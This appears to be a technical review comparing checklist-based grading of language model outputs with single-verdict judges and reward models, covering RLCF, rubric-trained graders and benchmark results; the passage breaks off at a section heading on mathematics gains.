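*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, October 2026) compared checklists with single verdicts, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. The comparison used 146 summaries that people had already labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources, and 160 other responses that people had labelled as faithful or containing made-up claims. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ten general checklist items for each dataset, ranked by importance. A response passed only if it satisfied every item.

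| Grading method | Consistent summaries passed (%) | Inconsistent summaries caught (%) | Faithful responses passed (%) | Unfaithful responses caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 91.1 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 88.1 |
| 3 items | 86.3 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| 6 items | 79.5 | 80.8 | 55.6 | 96.2 |
| 10 items | 76.7 | 83.6 | 41.2 | 95.0 |

On the summaries, the average of the two percentages falls from 83.6 with a single verdict to 80.2 with ten items. On the other responses, it is 84.4 with a single verdict, 85.0 with three items and 68.1 with ten. Three well-chosen items match human judgments about as well as a single verdict, but longer lists reject far too many responses that people had accepted.

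One checklist item caused much of the wrong rejection of faithful responses. It failed any response that drew a conclusion beyond what the source directly supports, and it rejected just over half of the faithful answers to questions. Answering a question from several passages usually takes some light inference, which the human annotators had accepted. When the judge read the same ten criteria as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful responses instead of 41.2%. A judge giving one verdict can decide that a borderline inference doesn't matter, but under strict success a single "no" fails the whole response.

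This also helps explain why longer lists could help in Shen and colleagues' study and hurt here. Both responses in a pair tend to fail an unreasonably strict item, which leaves their order unchanged. But when a response has to pass on its own, the same item causes good responses to fail.

A small number of human labels made the checklist less strict. Asgari and colleagues gave Opus 
 a set of 48 responses with their human labels and had it revise the ten checklist items. On 112 other responses, the share of faithful responses that passed rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the share of unfaithful responses caught fell by less than two percentage points.

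### When splitting a judgment helps

Shen and colleagues give a mathematical account of when adding items should help. Suppose that each of $m$ items favours the better of two responses by an average amount $\mu$, with random error of variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two items' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. With equal weights, their upper limit on the probability of choosing the worse response becomes

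$$e^{-R/2},\qquad R=\frac{m\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}.$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and $R$ grows in proportion to the number of items. If $\rho$ is 0.3, ten items give the same $R$ as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more items can never raise that equivalent above 3.3. Errors are likely to be correlated when one judge answers every item, because misunderstanding the response can affect several answers. The formula also assumes that every item favours the better response on average. An item that favours the worse one, like the ban on light inference, makes the total less reliable.

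Checklists should help most when a response has to meet specific requirements that a judge would otherwise overlook. Asgari and colleagues created an artificial task in which reports had to list the security problems in a company's cloud systems. Without a checklist, Sonnet passed every report that left out a major problem, because it had no instruction to check for completeness. With six items written for each system, it caught every flawed report and passed 95.8% of the correct ones. The test favours checklists, since the person who wrote the items knew which problems the researchers had planted.

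The same six items flagged none of the reports that left out a real problem that whoever wrote the items hadn't anticipated. A checklist score reflects only what its items mention. The Paris list gives the same score to a lively response and one that calls Paris the capital of Spain, but a judge comparing the full responses would probably tell them apart.

CheckEval gives the example of a conversation about a concert so bad that audience members had sued the band. The AI's reply included "I think it was really cool". It satisfied seven of the eight naturalness questions that Lee and colleagues list, and people also gave it full marks for naturalness. The reply does sound natural, but it makes little sense, and the checklist would need an item about some other quality to penalize that. Lee and colleagues add that yes/no answers suit long texts poorly, because one half may be clear and the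 other confused.

An open-ended item can help a checklist catch omissions its writer didn't anticipate. After seeing human-style labels on 36 security reports, Opus added a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. With this question, the checklist caught all the reports with unanticipated omissions. But the question is neither objective nor atomic. When Opus later reviewed the lists for ambiguity and gaps, it deleted the question for nearly every system, in one case calling it vague. The checklists then caught 25% of these omissions in one run and 8% in another.

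## Training on checklist-ranked preferences, compared with reward models

A grader can be tested on how well it predicts which response people prefer, or on whether a model gets better when trained on its scores. A grader can do well on one test and badly on the other. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares several graders by training the same small model on preferences from each. Checklists gave the best results on three of five benchmarks, although the reward models were mostly better at predicting preferences.

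### From conversations to preference pairs

RLCF's instructions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and AI models. The researchers left out conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than two turns. They generated a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and released the results as a dataset called *WildChecklists*. Training then has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in training, writes two responses to each instruction. A temperature of 1.3 makes the two more likely to differ.
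2. **Scoring.** A model ten times as large, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, grades both responses on every item, with help from checking programs. The weighted average of the item scores is the response's total.
3. **Filtering.** The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item, which is about 52,000 pairs.
4. **Training.** The response with the higher total becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected", and DPO goes through the pairs twice. In batches of 1,024 pairs, that comes to only about 100 updates.

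The filter removes pairs that are too similar to teach the model much. Because it compares scores on individual items, it can also keep pairs in which each response is better at something. For example, one Paris response might have three bullets but use the word "travel", while another avoids the word but has four bullets. With weights of 100 for the number of bullets, 100 for the subject and 50 for the banned word, their overall scores are 80 and 60. The responses differ by 100 points on two items, so the pair easily passes the filter. DPO then trains the model to favour the response with "travel" in it, so the model has to learn the ban from other pairs.

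The choice of filter seems to matter little. When the researchers selected pairs by the difference in totals instead, the results hardly changed until they discarded most of the data. With 90% discarded, scores fell sharply under both filters. The researchers take this as a sign that a model also needs pairs that are harder to tell apart. But the remaining 13,000 pairs provide only about 25 updates in two passes, so the model may have had too little training.

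The high temperature can make responses incoherent. In two of the three example pairs in the paper, one response breaks down into fragments of several languages, which a model like this rarely writes at normal settings. The paper doesn't report how many pairs are like this. If they are common, part of each grader's task was simply to distinguish coherent responses from incoherent ones.

### What each comparison isolates

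The researchers also trained the model in five other ways, each of which replaces a different part of the method.

In distillation, the small model learns without preferences, by imitating responses from the 72-billion-parameter model that serves as RLCF's judge. If distillation worked as well as RLCF, RLCF's gains could come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from the checklists.

Two comparisons use reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gives a response a single score, while ArmoRM-Llama3-8B combines scores for several qualities. In July 2025, the models ranked fourth and 24th, respectively, on RewardBench. The researchers used each model to rank pairs of responses and kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference in score.

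The other two comparisons use RLCF's own judge. In the UltraFeedback version, the judge rates every response on the same four principles, which tests whether the criteria need to be specific to the instruction. In the "AI Judge" version, the judge gets nearly the same prompt as in RLCF and averages 25 scores from 0 to 100, but has no checklist. This version is the closest to RLCF, though it also lacks the checking programs.

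| Training | FollowBench (strict success) | InFoBench | IFEval (strict, prompt level) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Distillation | 69.9 | 73.5 | 64.1 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 72.6 | 80.0 | 69.1 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| AI Judge | 70.3 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
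| RLCF | 75.3 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

RLCF raised FollowBench by 3.9 points, InFoBench by 6.0 and Arena-Hard by 3.3. Using the same judge without a checklist lowered all five benchmark scores. The checking programs don't explain this difference, at least on FollowBench, where RLCF without them still reached 73.8. Distillation from the larger model lowered four of the five scores, including Arena-Hard by 18.7 points.

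The judge may have done badly alone because it gave so many perfect scores. In two of the three example pairs, it gave both responses 100 out of 100, even though one of those four responses was nonsense. A tied pair either gets an arbitrary preference label or provides no training signal for DPO.

UltraFeedback's FollowBench score is uncertain. The paper reports an average of 72.6, but the scores for the five levels average 70.1, and three of them are identical to the AI Judge's. This looks like a copying error, but RLCF scores higher than either average.

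### Did RLCF improve every benchmark?

The paper's main claim, repeated on Apple's research site, is that RLCF is the only method to improve the model on every benchmark. The scores support this, but some gains are tiny. On IFEval's strict prompt-level measure, the score rose from 72.5 to 72.6, which is one more prompt out of 541.

The more forgiving "loose" measure rose more, from 75.0 to 77.3. RLCF raised the average of IFEval's four measures by 1.3 points, while all five alternatives lowered it.

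The gap between the loose and strict measures also helps explain Skywork's poor result. Training with Skywork lowered the strict score by 4.5 points but raised the loose one from 75.0 to 75.8. The model still followed most requirements, but it more often broke one by adding something like bold text or a friendly introduction, which is still a failure for a user who needs output in an exact format.

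On AlpacaEval, Skywork beat RLCF by 44.8 to 36.2. Correcting for length narrows the gap to 41.5 against 37.1, and with that correction UltraFeedback (38.7) and ArmoRM (38.1) also beat RLCF. The untrained model's corrected score was 36.2, so RLCF gained 0.9 points, or about seven of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, which could easily be chance. Skywork also beat RLCF narrowly on Arena-Hard, by 55.1 to 54.6, and by 50.3 to 48.4 after a correction for style.

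RLCF's lead over ArmoRM on InFoBench is also small, at 0.6 points overall, or about 14 of 2,250 questions. The two tied at 84.2 on the Easy Set. Most of RLCF's improvement over the untrained model came from the Hard Set, where the score rose from 76.0 to 84.0.

RLCF did best on the three tests that grade each requirement separately, and Skywork did best on the two that compare whole responses, so each did best on the tests that resemble its own grading. RLCF's gains aren't an artefact of that resemblance, since IFEval grades responses with programs, and people wrote or checked the questions in FollowBench and InFoBench. But the title "Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models" is too broad, because a developer who mainly wanted high ratings from a judge comparing whole responses would have done better with Skywork.

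### Why a less accurate grader can train better

On RewardBench, checklists were usually less accurate than the reward models. Checklists picked the preferred response in 80.7% of the "Chat Hard" pairs, compared with 89.9% for Skywork and 76.8% for ArmoRM. On reasoning, checklists scored 88.5%, compared with 98.1% for Skywork and 97.3% for ArmoRM.

The largest gap was on safety, where checklists scored 71.4%, Skywork 93.0% and ArmoRM 90.5%. This is expected because in many of the safety pairs the preferred response refuses a harmful request, but a checklist written from a request for a poison recipe is likely to include an item on whether the recipe is complete. The RLCF paper warns that the method can't replace safety training.

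The comparison slightly understates how well RLCF's checklists work. For RewardBench, the researchers generated checklists without giving the generator any responses from other models. For training, they used the candidate-based method, which includes such responses and gave better training results.

Still, the mismatch between accuracy and usefulness isn't new. The paper cites two earlier studies that found the same thing, including the one that introduced RewardBench 2. One reason may be that RewardBench checks only the order of two scores, while RLCF's pipeline also uses the size of the difference between them to decide which pairs to keep. The paper's examples show how much this can matter:

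| Pair of responses | Skywork | AI Judge | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Spanish translation / nonsense | 25.5 / 0.0 | 100 / 100 | 95.2 / 0.0 |
| Two good sentences using "dense" | 33.1 / 8.0 | 100 / 100 | 97.3 / 96.6 |
| Coherent answer on dyspraxia / nonsense | 77.2 / 0.0 | 100 / 0 | 83.6 / 13.6 |

(The checklist column gives the judge's scores, without the programs.)

The Skywork reward model's scores differ by about 25 points between two equally good sentences about a forest, and by about the same amount between a correct translation and nonsense. A filter based on these scores would treat both pairs as equally useful for training, so the model being trained would learn to prefer one good sentence over another. The two sentences' checklist scores differ by less than a point, so a filter based on those scores would almost certainly drop that pair. The researchers hand-picked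 these examples, though.

A second possible reason is that training can amplify a preference that a benchmark hardly penalises. A reward model that usually scores longer responses higher may still order most benchmark pairs correctly, because the longer response is often better. But when it ranks thousands of training pairs, the model trained on them learns to write more. Skywork's AlpacaEval results fit this explanation. Training with Skywork raised the score by 11.3 points, but by only 5.3 after the correction for length.

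Checklists can have this problem too. In a later comparison on the same Qwen model, online training with OnlineRubrics, which updates its criteria during training, raised the AlpacaEval score to 55.0. But the length-corrected score fell to 30.4, nearly six points below the untrained model's.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this kind of grading, offers another explanation. It cites a proof that over-optimization starts among the highest-scoring responses, where reward models can't reliably tell excellent responses from good ones. This is a serious problem for long training runs, because the model's responses keep moving into that range. It probably matters less for RLCF, which made about 100 updates using responses the model wrote before training.

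### Starting from a base model

RLCF's advantage is less clear when training starts from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. For this model, the researchers compared RLCF with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates responses from WildChat.

| Training | FollowBench (strict success) | InFoBench | IFEval (strict, prompt level) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 74.8 | 30.5 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
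| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.8 | 79.5 | 33.5 | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| RLCF | 51.7 | 80.5 | 35.9 | 19.4 | 11.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning scored 4.1 points higher than RLCF on FollowBench, but RLCF scored higher on the other four benchmarks. With RLCF, the Arena-Hard score fell by 0.2 points, or by 2.5 with the correction for style. The claim that RLCF improves results on every benchmark therefore holds only for the version of the model that could already follow instructions.

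The weaker result makes sense because DPO on a model's own samples can only make it favour the better of two responses it can already write. If both miss half of the instruction, ranking them doesn't show the model a complete response, as a good example would. Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples first anyway, so the result matters mostly to anyone hoping to skip that step.

### Other models, the larger judge and repeated rounds

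The main experiments used only Qwen2.5 models at every step. In the NeurIPS version of the RLCF paper, the method also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which were trained "off-policy", on pairs of responses from a different model. Dash and colleagues have since used checklist rewards to train Command R7B, from another family. So the method isn't specific to Qwen, but all of these models have seven or eight billion parameters, and a much larger model might already avoid most of the failures that the checklists catch.

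A second limit is that the judge is ten times the size of the model being trained. The AI Judge and UltraFeedback versions used the same judge and got worse results, so its size alone doesn't explain RLCF's gains. But a developer training a leading model has no larger model to use as a judge, and these experiments can't show whether RLCF would work without one.

The training is also offline, so the checklists never grade the new mistakes the model makes as it changes. One partial remedy is to repeat the process, with the updated model writing new responses for another round of DPO. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, report results for RLCF with repeated rounds:

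| Benchmark | Untrained | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average of four measures) | 77.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Arena-Hard (style-corrected) | 42.8 | 48.4 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | 36.2 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| WildBench | 48.7 | 50.5 | 49.7 |

Repeating the process improved three of these scores and lowered two. The two Arena-Hard scores moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the extra rounds made the model's style plainer and its content better. The original paper didn't include WildBench, a test built from difficult requests by real users. One round of RLCF raised the WildBench score by less than two points.

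Repeated rounds of training raised RLCF's score on IFBench from 28.2 to 32.0. The untrained model also scores 28.2, so the first round seems not to have improved the score.

Xu and colleagues, who are not the group behind ComplexIF, also retested the released RLCF model on InFoBench with the official evaluation scripts. It scored 81.5, compared with 84.1 originally, and the untrained model scored 76.0, compared with 78.1. The gain was therefore 5.5 points, close to the original 6.0. This supports the original measurement but isn't a full replication, because they didn't repeat the training. InFoBench scores for the same model can also differ by two points or more between papers, which is larger than many of the gaps between methods.

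### Reward models that use checklists

The RLCF paper ends with the open question of how to combine checklists with judges that learn from human preferences. In two 2026 studies, overlapping groups of researchers trained a checklist generator and a judge together, both with only eight billion parameters.

The more recent paper, *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), starts with a short period of imitation, then alternates between training the judge and the checklist generator. While the generator is fixed, the judge receives a reward when it scores the preferred response above the rejected one. While the judge is fixed, the generator receives a reward for writing a list that leads the judge to the right order, minus a penalty for long or repetitive lists. Apart from the initial imitation, training needs only a record of which response was preferred.

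When Jiang and colleagues' judge gave plain yes/no answers, 140 of the 488 InFoBench pairs in their test tied, and tied pairs are useless for DPO. They therefore scored each item by the judge's probability of answering "true" minus its probability of answering "false". This put 98 of the 140 tied pairs in the right order and preserved the order of 305 of the 312 pairs that were already correct.

Xu and colleagues' earlier system, Rubric-ARM, trains its two components in a similar way, but its judge reads both responses together and picks one. The two studies also include Rubric-RM, which learns to write and apply lists purely by imitation, and RIFL, the training method from the team behind the AdvancedIF benchmark. Each grader ranked responses for one round of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

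| Grader | IFEval (strict, prompt level) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 68.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 | not tested |
| RLCF | 72.6 | 54.6 | 37.1 | 50.5 |
| Rubric-RM | 73.9 | 52.9 | 41.3 | 53.6 |
| RIFL | 74.1 | 52.4 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 76.0 | 57.8 | 42.5 | 53.7 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 75.6 | 53.5 | 45.7 | 53.6 |

All four newer graders beat RLCF on every measure except Arena-Hard, where only Rubric-ARM did. The gains of three or more points on strict IFEval are especially useful because RLCF barely changed that score. Rubric-ARM also beat Skywork on all three benchmarks they share, so a checklist grader no longer has to do worse than a reward model on general conversation. The newer graders are also much smaller than RLCF's judge, which weakens the objection that checklist training needs a 72-billion-parameter model.

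The table isn't a controlled comparison of graders, though. The Skywork and RLCF scores on IFEval, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval come from the original paper, and the newer systems selected their pairs differently. Rubric-ARM, for example, keeps a pair only if its judge picks the same response when their order is reversed. Some of the improvement may come from cleaner pairs.

Written criteria don't always protect a grader from over-optimization. Jiang and colleagues had graders pick the best of $N$ responses to each of 100 WildBench prompts. With a good grader, the chosen response should keep improving as $N$ grows. With both Skywork and Rubric-RM, quality started to fall once $N$ exceeded eight, even though Rubric-RM uses checklists. RUBRIC-ARROW's choices stayed close to the best available. A language model judged quality using WildBench's own criteria, which may favour graders that work in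 a similar way.

The most direct test of checklists against a reward model in these studies uses online training. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, once with Skywork's score as the reward and once with RUBRIC-ARROW's:

| Reward | IFEval (strict, prompt level) | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.5 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 72.3 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
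| RUBRIC-ARROW | 76.2 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

The checklist reward did better on all three measures, including the test where Skywork had done much better than RLCF. But Skywork's results were also much better here than in the RLCF paper, where training with it lowered the IFEval score to 68.0. Some of the harm that the RLCF paper attributes to reward models therefore seems to come from the paper's offline setup or its choice of pairs. Skywork's reward model dates from 2024, and neither of the 2026 studies used a newer reward model of the same kind for training.

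## Item-by-item rewards compared with a single verdict

When RLCF's judge ranked training pairs without a checklist, the trained model got worse on all five benchmarks. That was offline training, with scores from 0 to 100. Dash and colleagues made a similar comparison online, with yes/no answers. The same judge either answered each checklist item separately or gave a single pass/fail verdict on the whole response, and GRPO trained a model on the result. They call the checklist method Soft-RLVR. Its "soft" reward is the pass rate, and its judge is a separate model that doesn't change during training. (Soft-SVeRL, the name in the paper's title, is the version in which the model grades itself.)

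The paper also proves a theorem about when splitting a judgment gives a better training signal.

### Strict success, partial credit and the gap between them

On Cohere's website, Dash and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for two mystery books in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, ending with "Happy reading!" A checklist for this request has five items. A response that leaves out both authors satisfies the other four, so it earns a reward of 0.8, even though the user would have to ask again.

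Let $S$ be a response's strict success (1 or 0) and $\bar S$ its partial credit (the pass rate), both as a perfect judge would grade them, and let $\Delta=\bar S-S$ be the gap between them. For the response without authors, $S$ is 0 and both $\bar S$ and $\Delta$ are 0.8. The gap is zero when a response satisfies every item or none, and largest for near misses. Dash and colleagues treat strict success as the real goal and partial credit as a distortion that may be worth accepting.

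### How averaging reduces noise

The benefit of splitting comes from averaging. Suppose the judge says yes to item $k$ with probability $\mu_k$. Its answer is 0 or 1, so the variance of the answer is $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$, which is largest when $\mu_k$ is one half and can't exceed 1/4. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variances add up, and dividing the total by $K$ divides the variance by $K^2$. The variance of the judged pass rate is therefore

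$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k)\;\le\;\frac{1}{K^2}\cdot\frac{K}{4}=\frac{1}{4K}.$$

For the five-item book list, the variance of the item-by-item reward is at most 0.05. A single verdict is one yes/no answer, so its variance can be as high as 0.25.

### The two conditions

In this kind of training, the update for a response is the direction that makes the response more probable, multiplied by the difference between its reward and a baseline. The direction and the baseline are the same however the judge grades, so the theorem can compare the methods by the average squared error between each method's reward and strict success.

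Comparing item-by-item rewards with a single verdict requires four probabilities. The *sensitivity* $p$ is the chance that a single verdict passes a complete response, and the *specificity* $q$ is the chance that it rejects an incomplete one. For the check of one checklist item, the sensitivity and specificity are $p'$ and $q'$.

For a complete response, the right reward is 1. A single verdict has an average squared error of $1-p$, and the checklist's error is at most $1-p'$. The checklist is therefore at least as accurate whenever

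$$p'\ge p.$$

For an incomplete response, the right reward is 0, and a single verdict's error is $1-q$. The judge wrongly accepts a share $1-q'$ of the failed items and correctly accepts a share $p'$ of the satisfied ones. Writing $\alpha'=p'+q'-1$, the checklist reward averages $1-q'+\alpha'\Delta$. Squaring this bias and adding the limit on the variance gives the other condition:

$$(1-q'+\alpha'\Delta)^2+\frac{1}{4K}\;\le\;1-q.$$

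A longer list reduces only the $1/(4K)$ term. It does nothing about the credit that incomplete responses get for the items they satisfy.

### Five items and a 20B judge

Dash and colleagues measured the four numbers by having two judges from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family grade the untrained model's responses, using IFEval's constraints as the checklist items. They compared the grades with the results of IFEval's checking programs.

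| | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete responses that a single verdict passes ($p$) | 0.477 | 0.552 |
| Incomplete responses that a single verdict rejects ($q$) | 0.662 | 0.709 |
| Satisfied items that the judge accepts ($p'$) | 0.873 | 0.860 |
| Failed items that the judge rejects ($q'$) | 0.717 | 0.712 |

For complete responses, the checklist is much more accurate than a single verdict. With the 20B judge and five items, the checklist's average squared error is about 0.04, compared with 0.52 for the single verdict, which rejects more than half of these responses.

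For incomplete responses, the limit $1-q$ is 0.338, and $\alpha'$ is 0.590:

| Items satisfied | Average checklist reward | Squared bias | Squared bias + 0.05 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.401 | 0.161 | 0.211 | holds |
| 2 of 5 | 0.519 | 0.269 | 0.319 | holds |
| 3 of 5 | 0.637 | 0.406 | 0.456 | fails |
| 4 of 5 | 0.755 | 0.570 | 0.620 | fails |

Near misses are the hard case. The response without authors should get 0 but gets about 0.76 on average.

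The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Since $1/(4K)$ is only an upper limit on the variance, a checklist can miss the condition slightly and still be more accurate than a single verdict. The checklist is still less accurate for responses with three or four satisfied items, because their squared bias alone is above 0.338. With this judge, once a response satisfies more than about half of the items, the checklist reward is no closer to strict success than a single verdict, however many items the list has.

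Dash and colleagues report that the bias from partial credit was small enough in 81.5% of their samples. This is only limited reassurance because, with the measured values and a list of ten items or fewer, a response can pass their test for bias only if it satisfies every item or none. That would also explain why the figure is identical for both judges. All-or-none results are common on IFEval, whose prompts have only one to three constraints, but they should be much rarer on the longer generated lists used in training.

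### Correlated errors

The theorem assumes that the judge's mistakes on different items are independent. Correlation weakens the benefit here, as it does in Shen and colleagues' formula. When any two items' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the limit on the variance becomes

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{4K}.$$

With $\rho=1$, this is 1/4 for any number of items, so the judge might as well have answered once.

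There is no published value of $\rho$ for these judges, but two studies suggest it isn't zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the "halo effect" in essay grading, where a grader's scores for separate qualities rise and fall together more than the essays justify. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The effect was at least as strong in human graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine *different* models, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

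Putting $\rho=0.26$ into the five-item example doubles the variance limit, from 0.05 to about 0.10. A response with two satisfied items then no longer meets the condition, and the two methods' real errors on it are almost equal. The checklist is still clearly better only for responses with one satisfied item or none.

### What matters within a group

The theorem measures a reward's distance from an ideal reward of 0 or 1, and by that measure the checklist reward looks poor for a model that often comes close to success. GRPO, however, only compares responses to the same prompt. The judged pass rate averages $(1-q')+\alpha'\bar S$, and the constant $1-q'$ is the same for every response in the group. Subtracting the group's mean therefore removes it, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of judging errors.

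Whether a complete response reliably scores above a near miss matters more for GRPO. We can estimate this roughly from the measured values for the 20B judge, assuming five checklist items and independent errors. "Noise" is the typical spread of the reward around its average.

| Reward | Complete response | 4 of 5 items | Difference | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
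| Pass rate | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Strict success, judged item by item | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The pass rate separates the two responses slightly less than a single verdict does, but with less than a third of the noise. So a checklist can give a better signal for GRPO even where the theorem's condition fails. The calculation probably overstates how well the single verdict does, because it assumes that the judge rejects a near miss as often as a hopeless response. Requiring every item to pass separates these two responses about as well as the pass rate does, which suggests that the benefit here comes from splitting the judgment into items rather than from partial credit.

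### Results in training

Like the 200-step comparison of checklist sources, the main experiments used Command R7B and DeepSeek R1's checklists, but they ran for 500 steps. The model already had extra fine-tuning on mathematics and code. It trained on 56,339 prompts with groups of eight responses. The last row of the table gives the result with exact rewards from checking programs.

| Reward | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
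|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 73.89 | 87.60 | 35.67 | 27.33 |
| Checklist, 20B judge | 84.20 | 89.60 | 39.33 | 28.67 |
| Checklist, 120B judge | 85.00 | 90.20 | 40.00 | 28.50 |
| Exact rule-based rewards | 88.92 | 87.80 | 36.83 | 28.00 |

The checklist rewards produced about 70% as much improvement as exact rewards, even though the 20B judge accepts more than a quarter of failed items. They also beat fine-tuning the same model on responses written by the 120B model, an approach that scored 81.93 on IFEval.

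The direct comparison with a single verdict depends on the judge:

| IFEval after training | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 80.80 | 85.58 |
| Checklist | 84.20 | 85.00 |

With the 20B judge, the checklist is ahead by 3.4 points on IFEval. With the 120B judge, the two are effectively tied, since the single verdict leads by only 0.58 points, or about three of the 541 prompts. Even the 3.4-point lead isn't certain, because chance alone can move a score on 541 prompts by roughly 1.5 points either way, and each figure comes from the best run among several learning rates.

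The single verdicts did surprisingly well for a method that rejects about half of all complete responses. One reason is that random errors mostly slow learning down. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) modelled GRPO with a judge that makes random errors. In its analysis, the direction of learning depends on $p+q-1$, which is the rate at which the judge passes good responses minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. The trained model improves if this value is above zero and gets worse if it is below zero. As long as the value stays above zero, more noise only slows the improvement. The paper's experiments on writing Python code matched this prediction. For single verdicts, the value is 0.139 with the 20B judge and 0.261 with the 120B judge, so the analysis predicts improvement with both.

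Another reason is that some of the "errors" may not be errors. For example, IFEval's programs don't check whether a book is science fiction, but a judge may reject *1984* and *Brave New World* because people often class them as political fiction. This rejection lowers the judge's measured sensitivity, although a user might agree with it. The item-level figures avoid this problem because each item covers only what the programs check. Part of the gap between 0.477 and 0.873 therefore comes from asking the judge different questions.

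### Splitting the judgment without partial credit

Unlike a single verdict, Soft-RLVR has the judge answer separate questions and gives incomplete responses some reward. The comparison above changes both of these at once. Other studies keep the separate questions and change only the reward.

He and colleagues, who created AdvancedIF, trained Llama 4 Maverick with a judge that graded every item separately. Before this training, the model achieved strict success on 51.4% of AdvancedIF's prompts. Training with partial credit raised this to 53.6%, and training with strict success raised it to 58.1%. The researchers suggest that partial credit lets the model settle for satisfying only some of the items and may also pass on more of the judge's mistakes. Oddly, partial credit raised the score on conversations by 13 points but lowered it on single requests by 11. The two scores may have been swapped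 by accident, which wouldn't affect the average.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) made the same comparison on three smaller models, using programs for the exact constraints and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge for the rest. These are the shares of prompts with strict success:

| Model | IFEval: untrained | IFEval: partial credit | IFEval: strict | AdvancedIF: untrained | AdvancedIF: partial credit | AdvancedIF: strict |
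|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.40 | 84.29 | 82.99 | 44.31 | 46.02 | 47.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.68 | 78.56 | 79.67 | 29.48 | 30.91 | 32.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.61 | 68.21 | 76.16 | 33.37 | 36.29 | 35.32 |

Strict success did better than partial credit in four of the six comparisons, but only one gap was large. On IFEval, Llama scored eight points lower with partial credit and ended up below its starting score. The partial-credit training became unstable, and Llama's success rate on the training prompts dropped sharply.

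The paper attributes the problem to ambiguity in the reward. A response about Paris with three bullets and the word "travel" earns 2/3, and so does one with four bullets but no "travel". GRPO gives both the same advantage, so the model can't learn from the reward which part of either response to keep. The paper proposes adding a small model that predicts which words matter for each item, so that training can reward or penalise those words specifically. With this addition, Llama's IFEval score under partial credit rose to 74.49.

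Strict success is still not always the better choice, because it gives a model nothing to learn from when every response in a group fails. This will happen often if the checklists are long or the model is weak. Command R7B started at 73.89 on IFEval and Llama 4 Maverick at 51.4 on AdvancedIF, so both models produced responses that met every requirement often enough to learn from them. These benchmarks also favour strict success because they mostly count such responses.

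### What happens as judges improve

Replacing the 20B judge with the 120B judge raised the sensitivity of single verdicts from 0.477 to 0.552 and their specificity from 0.662 to 0.709, but answers to individual items didn't improve. In the five-item example, the higher specificity lowers the limit $1-q$ from 0.338 to 0.291, and a response with two satisfied items no longer meets the condition. These differences fit the training results, where the larger judge added 4.8 points to the single-verdict score and only 0.8 to the checklist score.

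If the pattern continues, checklists will offer little advantage for short instructions with clear rules, since today's best judges are much stronger than GPT-OSS-120B. But two judges are too few to establish a trend. A single verdict takes less compute, because the judge answers once per response instead of once per item. However, a long professional request with 20 or more requirements gives even a strong judge more chances to overlook something.

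Checklists don't make up for a judge that is too weak. When the untrained Command R7B served as the judge, with DeepSeek R1's checklists, the trained model scored 73.83 after 200 steps, almost exactly where it started. The choice among strong judges also matters. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same four-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, the results varied substantially. Simply averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge.

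### The gains in mathematics

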